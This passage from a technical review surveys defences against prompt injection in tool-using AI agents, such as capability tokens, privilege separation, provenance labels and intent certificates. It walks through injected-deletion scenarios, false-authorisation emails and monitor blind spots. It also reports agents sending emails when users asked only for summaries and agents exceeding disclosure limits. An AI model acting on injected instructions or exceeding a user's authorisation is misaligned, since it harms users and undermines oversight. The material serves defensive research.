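### A separate capability for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a new capability for each tool call. The agent's tools sit behind a wrapper, and the agent cannot reach them any other way. When the model proposes a call, it also declares an intent from a fixed list, such as `pay_bill`. A policy engine, which contains no language model, then checks seven conditions:

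1. The system has not suspended the agent for earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The policy lists the requested capability.
3. Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, don't come solely from untrusted text.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds any capabilities that the policy requires first.
7. The new capability would not complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.

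If all seven hold, the engine issues a signed token for one action on one resource, tied to the agent and the session. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A gateway checks the token again before passing the call to the tool. Each of these steps takes less than a fifth of a millisecond.

The model supplies the declared intent, so in case 2 a misled model could declare `clean_up` and pass the fourth check. AgentCap would still deny the deletion if the policy protected the path argument, because the path came only from the web page. This protection comes from checking the argument's origin, and the token's short life adds little. In one of the paper's controlled tests, a baseline that limited only lifetime and number of calls allowed eight calls before it ran out.

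The trust score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after each denied or otherwise anomalous call, so three in a row reduce it to 0.274 and suspend the agent. This helps against an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but not against a single harmful call that passes the checks. An agent also recovers slowly from a mistaken denial. The banking example requires a score of 0.8 to send money, and at the default recovery rate, an agent that fell to 0.56 after one denial would need about 79 normal outcomes to qualify again.

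The researchers tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked runs covering banking, travel, Slack messages and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of user tasks that agents completed under attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
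|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3 to 12 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o needed no tool call, because they only changed the agent's written answer. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

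These are good results, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once and wrote the policies from the benchmarks' own tools and tasks. They froze each AgentDojo policy before testing and included no rules against particular attack texts. Still, the results only show how well limits work when they fit the tasks closely, and a company would have to write policies for tasks its employees haven't thought of yet.

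### Passing authority to another agent

Many agents hand part of a task to a second agent, called a sub-agent. In tests of coding agents, Li and colleagues found that sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. A sub-agent that only has to read a web page can therefore delete everything its parent can.

AgentCap requires authority to shrink as agents pass it on. Let the parent's token permit action $a$ on resource $r$, with $b$ calls remaining, expiry time $e$ and $d$ further handovers allowed. The sub-agent's token, marked with primes, must satisfy

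$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \leq b, \quad e' \leq e, \quad d' < d$$

A parent that may delete `reports/2025` once in the next 30 seconds could therefore give a sub-agent the same right for 10 seconds, but not a right to delete `reports/2026`. Because $d$ falls with every handover, the chain must end. Each agent signs the token it passes on, and the gateway checks every signature back to the policy engine. In the controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

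Because the rule requires $r'$ to equal $r$, a parent that may delete anything in `reports` cannot pass on the right to delete only the 2025 folder. Macaroons, an older kind of token, are more flexible because the holder can add restrictions before passing one on, such as who may use it or for how long.

Giving a subagent a narrower token doesn't help if the parent agent that issues it has read the hostile text. The parent can pass on a valid right to delete `reports/2025` because it followed an instruction on a web page.

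### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The agent would be safer if the model that can take actions never read untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) gives the job of reading that text to a separate, quarantined model. Only the privileged model, which never sees the text, can choose actions.

Earlier designs of this kind let the quarantined model return only sealed values, which the user can read but the privileged model cannot. That is enough for case 2, because the quarantined model writes the summary, the agent program shows it to the user, and the instruction to delete `reports/2025` never reaches a model that could act on it. It isn't enough when the next action depends on what the text says, as it does when fixing a bug that a stranger reported.

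Jacob and colleagues therefore let the quarantined model return only types of data that leave no room for a new instruction: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer has fixed in advance. The model may return several of these together, but only in short lists, because an attacker could otherwise encode a message in a long series of numbers.

The researchers built three agents this way. The table compares each one with an unprotected version. Here, task completion is measured without an attack.

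| Agent and test | What the quarantined model returns | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent, 500 requests, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Calendar agent, 100 pairs of people, GPT-4o | Meeting times from a fixed list | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug-fixing agent, 180 bug reports, GPT-5.2 | The type of bug, file numbers, line numbers and similar details | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

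The shopping and calendar agents performed as well as before because they need only a few numbers or times from the outside text. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes because bug reports describe problems in ordinary language, much of which doesn't fit into a category and some line numbers. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked.

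An attacker can still send false data through the permitted types. In case 5, the quarantined model reads ticket 41 and chooses one folder from a list of those in `reports`. An attacker who edits the ticket cannot make the agent delete the user's photographs, which aren't on the list, but can make it delete `reports/2026` instead of `reports/2025`. The user then loses the wrong folder, just as they could through prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection, so the zeros in the table don't cover it.

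In case 3, where a file inside the 2025 folder contains the hostile instruction, the choice of fields matters more. If the quarantined model can only output whether it found anything the user should keep, the attacker cannot name the 2026 folder but can still influence whether the agent deletes the 2025 folder.

### Permissions that shrink as the agent reads

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) lets the same model read and act, but reduces its authority according to whose text it has read. The system keeps a list of principals, the people or agents whose text influenced the current run. The agent may perform an action only if every principal has permission to perform it.

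Let $P(u, a)$ mean that principal $u$ may perform action $a$ under the organisation's existing access controls. Let $\text{DC}(e, a)$ be the set of principals who influenced run $e$ or supplied the arguments that decide what $a$ does. Conflux allows $a$ only if

$$\forall u \in \text{DC}(e, a),\ P(u, a)$$

In case 1, the only principal is the user, who has permission to delete `reports/2025`. In case 2, the web page's author is also a principal. The author doesn't have permission to delete the folder, so Conflux blocks the deletion without having to detect that the page is hostile. Conflux also blocks the action if it cannot determine who wrote something.

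The rule handles case 5 unusually well if the ticketing system records edits accurately. The agent acts on a deletion ticket from a colleague who is allowed to delete reports, unless an outsider has edited the ticket.

Reading more can only reduce the agent's permissions. In case 3, once the agent opens the file with the hostile instruction, the attacker joins the list, and Conflux blocks both the injected deletion and the deletion of `reports/2025` that the user requested. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest ordering the steps so that an agent acts before it reads outside text, or reads that text in a separate branch. This helps only if the action doesn't depend on the text.

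Many useful tasks depend on text from people with fewer rights. Suppose a customer emails a shop to ask for a refund. The customer has no permission to issue refunds, so under this rule an agent that has read the email may not issue one either. Similarly, intersecting the permissions of Hardy's compiler with the user's would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, because the user had no right to write in SYSX. A rule for delegation could permit such cases, but Conflux doesn't yet enable delegation while an agent is running.

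Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents an action whenever someone who influenced it lacks permission for it. The proof's assumptions include that every action passes through the check and that the system records everyone whose input affected the model. They call accurate records the most contestable assumption. If a trusted employee copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only the employee as its author, the record omits the attacker. An attacker who controls a message relay could also influence the agent without writing anything, by withholding a trusted person's message.

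The theorem does not cover an attacker who is allowed to perform the action, such as a disgruntled colleague with permission to delete reports. There is also no evidence yet on how Conflux performs with writes. Its AgentDojo runs only read data, so they give no attack success rate for deletions, and the paper makes no claim about how many tasks an agent could complete.

### What delegated tokens record

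When the reports are on an online service, the request has to carry the limits. Services commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to her account without sharing her password. The program receives a token with one or more scopes, such as `files.read`. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that such a scope doesn't specify the task, the relevant documents or the number of calls.

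Two extensions to OAuth add some of this information. With token exchange, a program trades one token for another that can identify both the user and the program acting for her. Rich authorization requests replace the short scope with a structured description of what the program may do. Combined, they could produce a token with these contents:

```
{
  "sub": "user-1000",
  "act": { "sub": "reports-agent" },
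  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "folder_change",
    "actions": ["delete"],
    "identifier": "reports-2025",
    "purpose": "yearly clean-up"
  }]
}
```

The `sub` field at the top identifies the user, and `act` identifies the agent. The rest limits the token to deleting one folder and declares a purpose in a field that this imaginary document service has defined. The service can use the token to refuse a deletion of `reports-2026`, and its log can show that an agent made the request on the user's behalf.

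The token does not record what text prompted the request. In the earlier archive example, the agent would present the same token whether it had compared the files or acted on the hostile note. The token's purpose would still be "yearly clean-up", because the agent program requested the token before the model opened the folder.

Restrictions on a task can also be lost when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction to reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and no information showing that the user asked only for a summary.

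The review finds a similar gap in the identity systems of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. These systems can restrict which tools or services an agent uses, but the agent's credentials do not show which task justifies a particular call.

### Who writes the limits

All of these designs depend on someone knowing what a task needs. The model that carries out the task is a poor choice for this role because, as *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues, an injection that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the limit on that call. Mellafe Zuvic wants the organisation that runs the agent to write the limits without using any model output.

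Mellafe Zuvic examined three common pieces of software for building agents: the libraries LangChain and LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. A gate with a list of verified accounts denied the same call.

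Such a list suits payout accounts, which rarely change. But the company can't list in advance which folders a user will want to delete. She could write the limits herself for each task, but that would mean doing much of the work she wanted the agent to do. Several systems therefore use a model to derive the limits from her request before the agent starts.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how often such limits are wrong. The test used 100 office tasks at a fictional company and 15 kinds of permission, such as reading email or reading a database. RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 similar tasks, granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld at least one necessary permission in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, granted too much in 42% of tasks and too little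 in 11%.

Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use that required missing permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and an average precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met it at any of the six settings tested. The limits were still much tighter than those based on a person's job. Weighted by risk, department limits removed 27.9% of the permissions an agent would otherwise hold, and adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%. Both figures include permissions removed by mistake.

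The permissions in this test are also broader than the ones in the five cases. A permission to read or change files doesn't distinguish `reports/2025` from `reports/2026`, so even a perfect score would leave case 3 unsolved.

People also make mistakes when setting these limits. Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), compared a model's list of necessary permissions with a human's for 60 tasks. The lists matched exactly for 68.3% of the tasks, and a review attributed 10 of the 20 disagreements to the human. In AgentCap, an automatic check of a customer-service policy found two conflicting rules that prevented any agent from ever obtaining the capability to delete a customer.

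A model can also set limits that are too strict because it cannot predict how a task will develop. In Progent, an earlier system, the agent's model generates the policies at run time. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68.0% of tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted.

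*SkillScope* (2026), which looks for excessive permissions in packaged agent instructions, does better by checking specific actions against a specific task. It found 93.1% of the actions that went beyond what the task needed, and 93.5% of the actions it flagged were excessive. Checking a known action is easier than predicting every permission before the work begins.

Attackers can exploit both kinds of error. Noyan warns that a model will grant too much if an attacker has influenced the task description, which could happen in case 5 if the ticket's text became part of that description. When a limit is too narrow, the agent may have to ask the user for another permission halfway through the task. By then it may have read a hostile page, which could have prompted the request.

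## Checking each action against the user's request

An action-level check decides on each tool call after the agent proposes it and before it runs, so the system doesn't have to predict every permission a task will need. The term covers two designs. A static action rule receives only the tool and its arguments, so it gives the same answer whatever the user asked for. A contextual check also receives the user's request and a record of the session.

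### Rules on tools and arguments

A static action rule can use more information than a kernel monitor or a firewall can. For example, a tool call to send an email includes the operation, the recipient and the text, so an administrator can ban emails to outside addresses. Errico's AARM specification includes an example rule that denies any database command containing `DROP DATABASE`. The rule still applies if hostile text makes the model treat deleting the database as an urgent request from the chief executive.

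SafeClaw, a commercial product from Authensor, applies rules of this kind to files. An example policy in Authensor's *Prompt Injection Leading to Unauthorized File Access* (2026) lets an agent read and write in `/project/src/` and read in `/project/docs/`, but denies access to all other files. Authensor claims that such checks are "immune to prompt injection" because the software inspects the action instead of the prompt or the model's reasoning.

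This is true only in the sense that hostile text can't change what the rule allows. Suppose a coding agent reads a README file containing an instruction to replace `/project/src/login.py` with a version that accepts any password. SafeClaw's example policy lets the agent write to that folder, so it allows the injected write just as it would allow one the user requested. The policy does block the attack that Authensor describes, in which the agent reads `/etc/passwd` and copies it to `/tmp`, because both paths are outside the project.

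Authensor criticises sandboxes because they can't distinguish a legitimate read from an injected one when "both are file_read operations from the same process". Its own rules can't make that distinction either inside the folders they allow. Authensor also recommends treating a burst of denials as a sign of prompt injection, but an injected write to an allowed path would appear in the log as an ordinary approved action. The company says each check takes less than a millisecond, but offers no test results for this or for its security claims.

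### What the request adds

The table compares a static rule that allows deletions anywhere in `reports` with a check that also has the user's message.

| Case | Static rule | Check against the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requested deletion | Allow | Allow |
| 2. Injected deletion during a summary | Allow | Deny, because she asked only for a summary |
| 3. Requested deletion that an injection extends | Allow both | Allow `reports/2025` and deny `reports/2026` |
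| 4. Injected deletion of a system file | Deny | Deny |
| 5. Deletion that a ticket describes | Allow, if the path is in `reports` | Unclear, because her message names only the ticket |

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a system can't decide whether an action is authorised from the action alone. One of them examined all 45 injected tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, another set of security tests for agents, and for each one found a routine situation in which a user might want it. A customer with a daily transfer limit might pay a $30,000 house deposit in instalments below $10,000, which looks suspicious out of context. Making an outsider the owner of a software project could be an attack, or the user could be handing the project to a new technical lead on their first day.

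These scenarios show that a legitimate use is possible, but it may be rare. A company whose staff never send money in instalments would lose little by banning the practice. But deletions and overwrites are routine in much of the work people give to agents, so banning them would disrupt more legitimate work.

Siu and colleagues propose four questions for a contextual check: whether the source of the command had authority to give it, whether the agent's overall objective is authorised, whether this action serves that objective, and whether any information crosses a boundary it shouldn't. The system has to apply all four together. In case 2, if the agent has already adopted the web page's instruction to delete `reports/2025` as its objective, the deletion serves that objective, and a check limited to whether the action fitted the agent's plan would approve it. The deletion fails the full check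 because the page had no authority to set the objective.

### Four classes of action

Errico turns the distinction between static and contextual decisions into four classes of action.

| Class | Decision without context | What the context shows | Final decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Deny | Ignored | Deny | Dropping the production database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | A conflict with the request | Deny | Emailing an outside address just after reading customers' personal data |
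| Context-dependent allow | Deny | A match with the request | Allow, or ask a person | Deleting records after the user asked to "clean up my test data" |
| Context-dependent defer | Allow or deny | Too little, or contradictory signs | Suspend the action | Changing a credential outside the usual maintenance period |

A policy in AARM is a function of the action $a$ and the accumulated context $C$:

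$$\pi(a, C) \to \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}, \text{modify}, \text{ask a person}, \text{defer}\}$$

The context begins with the user's request. After each step, the system adds the action, its output, and facts derived from them, such as whether the agent has read confidential data. This lets AARM deny the deletion in case 2 even though the agent has permission to delete the folder.

Deferral suits case 5, where the system could suspend the deletion until someone has checked who wrote the path in ticket 41. Under AARM, any later action that depends on the suspended one must wait too. If no answer arrives in time, the system denies the action. It also refuses new actions once too many are waiting, so that an agent can't create an endless queue.

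AARM leaves open how to decide whether an action matches the request. One optional method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For the original request $r_0$ and the latest action $a_n$, the system calculates

$$d(r_0, a_n) = 1 - \cos\bigl(\text{embed}(r_0), \text{embed}(a_n)\bigr)$$

A large distance suggests that the agent has drifted from its task. This could help in case 2, since deleting a folder has little to do with summarising a web page. It would probably fail in case 3, because "delete `reports/2025`" and "delete `reports/2026`" differ by one digit and mean nearly the same thing. An exact comparison of the two paths would work better there.

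The check also needs reliable access to the user's request. A gateway between the agent and its tools receives only the calls and their results unless the application passes on the user's message at the start of the session. A check inside the agent's software has access to the whole conversation, but a bug or a badly connected tool could let calls bypass it.

Errico reports no measurements of security or task completion. He estimates that static rules take less than a millisecond and that computing embeddings could add tens to hundreds of milliseconds to each action. He also leaves open whether software can infer intent reliably, or whether some attacks will always look the same as legitimate work.

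### A bounded record of the request

A contextual check is easier to enforce if the system first turns the user's message into specific limits. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, do this with an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the user asked for. It lists the kinds of action requested, the objects they may affect, the largest effect they may have and when the certificate expires. It also states whether the system must review an action before carrying it out.

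Suppose the user writes "delete record rec-123 because it is a duplicate". The certificate permits deletion, limits it to `rec-123` and requires a preview of the effects. If the agent tries to delete `rec-124`, the gateway blocks the call. The preview is tied to the exact call, so an agent can't preview one deletion and then carry out a different one.

Let $I^+$ and $I^-$ be the kinds of action that certificate $C$ allows and forbids, and let $B_R$ and $B_E$ be its limits on objects and effects. A call to tool $t$ with arguments $x$ and estimated effect $\hat{e}$ is consistent with the certificate only if

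$$\text{Class}(t) \subseteq I^+ \;\wedge\; \text{Class}(t) \cap I^- = \emptyset \;\wedge\; B_R(x) \;\wedge\; B_E(\hat{e})$$

The gateway creates certificates only from the user's authenticated message, never from attachments, web pages or tool results. In case 2, the certificate allows reading and summarising. The gateway therefore hides the deletion tool from the model and denies any call to it.

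Some requests need more than one certificate. If the user writes "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the first certificate allows only reading. The system issues another for the deletion after she approves a record. In case 5, the agent could likewise show her the folder that the ticket names and wait for her approval, which would protect `reports/2026` if she noticed the wrong year.

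A certificate can only remove permissions the agent already has, so even a badly wrong one can't give the agent new permissions. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because it requires an accurate certificate and a correct estimate of what the tool will do.

Zhu and Wang tested the system with three open-weight models, which both proposed the actions and wrote the certificates. Each model attempted 34 synthetic tasks three times, for 306 trials. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system carried out no unsafe actions. However, it accepted 40 drafts of actions that went beyond the request. In 24 of these, the agent had tried to create a record with an enlarged amount. A draft changes nothing until someone approves it, but a hurried reviewer might approve one.

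The certificates contributed little to the absence of unsafe actions, because they ran on top of OpenPort, which already turns risky writes into drafts. OpenPort without certificates also carried out no unsafe actions in a separate test of 176 tasks. In that test, however, every attack or ambiguous task left an unnecessary high-risk tool visible or led to an unjustified draft or action when there were no certificates, and none did with certificates written by the researchers.

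Safety also came with a large loss of useful work. None of the 108 harmless trials in the test with real models finished without a review. In 36 of them the system produced a draft for someone to approve, and in 67 the model made a malformed call. The 95th-percentile completion time ranged from 9.95 to 49.87 seconds, depending on the model.

Another test helps explain the 40 drafts. The models identified the requested kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but its exact objects in only 18% to 58%. A model may therefore record that the user wants a deletion but not which folder she named, and case 3 depends on that detail. Zhu and Wang applied stricter limits to the recorded results and found that all 40 drafts would have failed the check, but the share of harmless trials with a usable result would also have fallen, from 33.3% to 13.9%.

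### Calling a judge when the rules run out

Precise limits can also leave out a step that the task turns out to need. A user might ask an agent to reply to an email with a file from her cloud drive, and the agent may find that it must search the drive first. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) combines fixed rules with a language model that can approve such extra steps.

Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. It receives only the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, so a hostile web page can't influence it. Each permission specifies a tool, its allowed effect, where its arguments may come from, and how often and at which stage of the task the agent may use it.

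Ordinary software then checks every call. It represents the permissions as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can happen only when the right tokens are in place. The user's request creates the tokens that authorise actions. Tool results enter the diagram as data and cannot create these tokens, whatever instructions they contain.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but a message from someone else tells the agent to send the money to another account. The tool and the amount are still correct, but the account number didn't come from the bill, so ToolFence blocks the payment. It also blocks a second payment to the correct account if the user authorised only one.

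ToolFence calls its judge, another language model, only when the agent proposes a step that the permissions don't cover. The judge checks whether the user's request requires that step. If it approves, ToolFence adds a limited permission and checks the call again. Later calls of the same kind pass through the ordinary check without another judgement, which saves time.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four sets of attacks with four models. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 21.2% to 0%. When there was no attack, it lowered task completion by 2.0 percentage points. On a smaller set of timed runs, agents using ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as undefended agents, while those using CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks the sources of data, took 12.95 times as long. These results are much more practical than Zhu and Wang's, although the two studies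 used different tasks and models.

ToolFence still depends on the sources the user chooses. In the payment example, an attacker who can edit the bill can change the recipient's account number, and the number will still come from the file she named. Case 5 has the same weakness if the attacker can edit ticket 41. The judge is also a language model, so it may approve an unnecessary step or refuse a necessary one.

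### False claims of authorisation

Many agents have no separate check, so the model itself must decide whether the user authorised an action. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well models do this with pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the assistant already had authorisation to reply, while in the other, the sender made an ordinary request with no such claim.

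They first ran two prompt-injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 of these emails. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority higher than a randomly chosen one without. AUROC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. It was 0.43 for Prompt Guard and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2.

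The emails contained none of the phrases such classifiers learn to recognise, so the low scores are not surprising. The classifiers also didn't receive the user's instructions, so they couldn't check the claims.

The researchers then tested two email assistants, one running Llama 3.3 70B and the other running SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. In half of the tests, the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have sent a reply. In the other half, the user asked for replies. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

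| Model | User's request | Ordinary email | Email claiming authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Summary only | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign 70B | Summary only | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reply | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | Reply | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claims increased unwanted replies by only three or four percentage points. The larger problem was that both models often replied to ordinary emails when the user had asked only for a summary. SecAlign did worse than the model it was meant to improve. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have been designed for simpler situations, in which an assistant either never acts on outside text or faces obvious attack phrases.

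Neither model sent an email on a set of 4,300 attacks that were more conventional. But when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%. SecAlign's training apparently made it less likely to report an attack, which matters if a person relies on those warnings.

An automated procedure that kept revising its false claims succeeded in 96.7% of attempts against an email assistant, compared with under 1% for a fixed set of attacks. A low success rate on fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who adapts. In the same research, when one message contained several requests, permission for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases. The injected deletion in case 3 relies on a similar mistake, since the user had authorised deleting a different folder.

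In these experiments, the models read the hostile email before deciding what to do. Zhu and Wang's certificates and ToolFence's initial permissions come from the user's message alone, so a false claim in an email can't change them directly. But this separation can also make a system ignore a genuine approval, so designers again have to choose between two errors.

### When approved actions add up to an unapproved whole

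Even if a system judges every action correctly, the actions together may break a rule. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that schedules a meeting for a user who lets it share when she is free, but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, her free times are the same but the busy slot contains a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but comparing them shows that the private reason affected what the assistant disclosed.

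Like other bans on information flow, the rule that the assistant broke concerns pairs of runs. For runs $t$ and $t'$, let $\text{low}$ be the stated purpose and other permitted inputs, $\text{hi}$ the private context, $D$ the part of that context the purpose allows the assistant to use, and $\alpha(\text{obs})$ the relevant content of what it discloses. The rule requires that

$$\text{low}(t) = \text{low}(t') \wedge D(\text{hi}(t)) = D(\text{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\text{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\text{obs}(t'))$$

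In the example, the left side holds because the purpose and free times are the same, but the right side fails because the assistant offers different slots.

A monitor that checks one run at a time can't detect this violation without raising false alarms. Any run satisfies the rule when compared with itself, so no single run breaks it. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, including both runs in a violating pair, whatever method it uses to check them.

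Comparing runs avoids this limit but doesn't always give a certain answer. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the assistant might offer different slots by chance. The monitor then has to compare many runs and estimate whether the private reason makes a difference. Alternatively, a developer could prevent the leak by giving only the free times to the model that writes the offer.

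This theorem covers disclosures that depend on unauthorised context, a much narrower problem than prompt injection. Pandey and colleagues class actions outside the user's task as violations that a monitor can detect from a single run. The injected deletion in case 2 is such an action.

A test of nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, illustrated the difference. Each judge reviewed ten versions of the scheduling example three times, one action at a time. Eight judges blocked nothing in their 30 trials, and Kimi K2.6 blocked an action in three. Kimi also blocked an action in one of 30 harmless trials, so its three blocks probably reflect general caution. All nine judges blocked an obvious injected action, forwarding data to an outsider, in every trial.

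When the judges saw both runs together, eight of the nine detected the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17. The judges were right to approve the individual actions, since each was harmless by itself. The experiment shows that they lacked the necessary information, not that they reasoned badly.

None of the six designs that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs in this way. AttriGuard, which was not among the six, queries the model a second time but doesn't test whether a private fact changed what the agent disclosed.

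Pandey and colleagues also looked for the violation in a working agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their first analysis seemed to show a leak, but the software had counted a word that happened to differ between the two sets of messages. The agent had offered the same slots in both. After correcting this mistake, they found no leaks in 80 runs, so the true leak rate on that task is below about 3.7%, with 95% confidence.

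A separate experiment tested a different kind of failure, one that a monitor can detect within a single run. The user allowed an agent to disclose a limited amount of information from her calendar. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed the limit. An agent using Qwen3-30B exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs. Adding a guard that checked each action against the stated purpose made almost no difference, as the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. An agent using Gemma 4 never exceeded it.

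With a guard that kept a running total, no failures occurred in 60 runs, and the guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. The same method could limit deletions. If the user asks an agent to remove up to ten old drafts, the guard can count the deletions and block the eleventh. But if the request is to remove "a few", someone or something has to choose the limit.

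## Tracking where each argument came from

Checking a tool call against the user's request requires working out what she wanted. Tracing where the call's values came from is often easier. If she asked for a summary of a web page and the agent proposes to delete `reports/2025`, the path came from the page, because she never mentioned that folder. A system that records this can refuse the deletion without interpreting her request or deciding whether the page is hostile.

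AgentCap and ToolFence already use such a record, called provenance, as one check among several. Other systems make it the centre of the defence.

### Labels on values

The technique comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security older than language models. The system labels each value that a program handles. An integrity label records how much the system trusts the value's source, and a confidentiality label records who may learn the value. Confidentiality labels help prevent leaks, but integrity labels matter more for unwanted writes and deletions.

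When a program combines two values, the result takes the lower trust level of the two. Suppose the user's message supplies `reports/` and a less trusted ticket supplies `2026`. The combined path `reports/2026` gets the ticket's trust level, so an attacker can't make a path trustworthy by attaching it to something the user wrote. Before each tool call, the system compares the arguments' trust levels with the level the tool requires.

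In a conventional program, software can track trust labels from one instruction to the next. This is harder with a language model, because any word it writes may depend on anything in its context. If every value the model wrote inherited the lowest trust level in the context, a single web page would make all later arguments untrusted, even a path that the user had typed. Conflux has a similar limitation, which is why it blocks both the requested deletion and the injected one in case 3. To block only the injected deletion, a system needs a separate label for each value.

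Two systems from 2025 are the usual starting points. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, CaMeL, which splits the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one, as Jacob and colleagues' agents do. The privileged model turns the user's request into a plan before the agent reads any outside text. CaMeL then makes the agent follow the plan and checks the data that flows into each call. In case 2, the plan contains a fetch and a summary, and nothing on the page can add a deletion to it.

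*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, which labels data for integrity and confidentiality while the agent works and applies a fixed policy to those labels. A policy could, for example, forbid any deletion that depends on low-integrity data.

CaMeL's early plan is also its main weakness, because many tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites a result in which agents using CaMeL completed 0% of AgentDyn, a set of open-ended shopping, programming and household tasks.

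### Giving each argument a role

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that trust should be assigned to each argument of a tool call, not to the call as a whole. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise evil.com and email the summary to boss@company.com. The web page has to influence the body of the email, because the user asked for a summary of it, but it must not determine the recipient.

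The PACT system gives every tool a contract that assigns a role to each argument. It has four trust levels. From highest to lowest, they are TRUSTED for constants set by the agent's own software, USER for the user's words, TOOL_OUTPUT for results from internal tools, and EXTERNAL for web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services.

| Role | Typical arguments | Lowest trust accepted by default |
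|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipients, web addresses, file paths, accounts | USER |
| Command | Shell commands, queries that change data | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Passwords, API keys | TRUSTED |
| Content | Message bodies, summaries, reports | EXTERNAL |
| Selector | Object IDs, search filters | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Settings such as `overwrite` | Depends on the tool |

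Targets, commands and credentials are authority-bearing arguments, which decide where an action lands or what it does. Content arguments usually just carry text.

Each value $v$ has a tag with three parts:

$$\pi(v) = \langle \mathcal{O}(v), \tau(v), \mathcal{B}(v) \rangle$$

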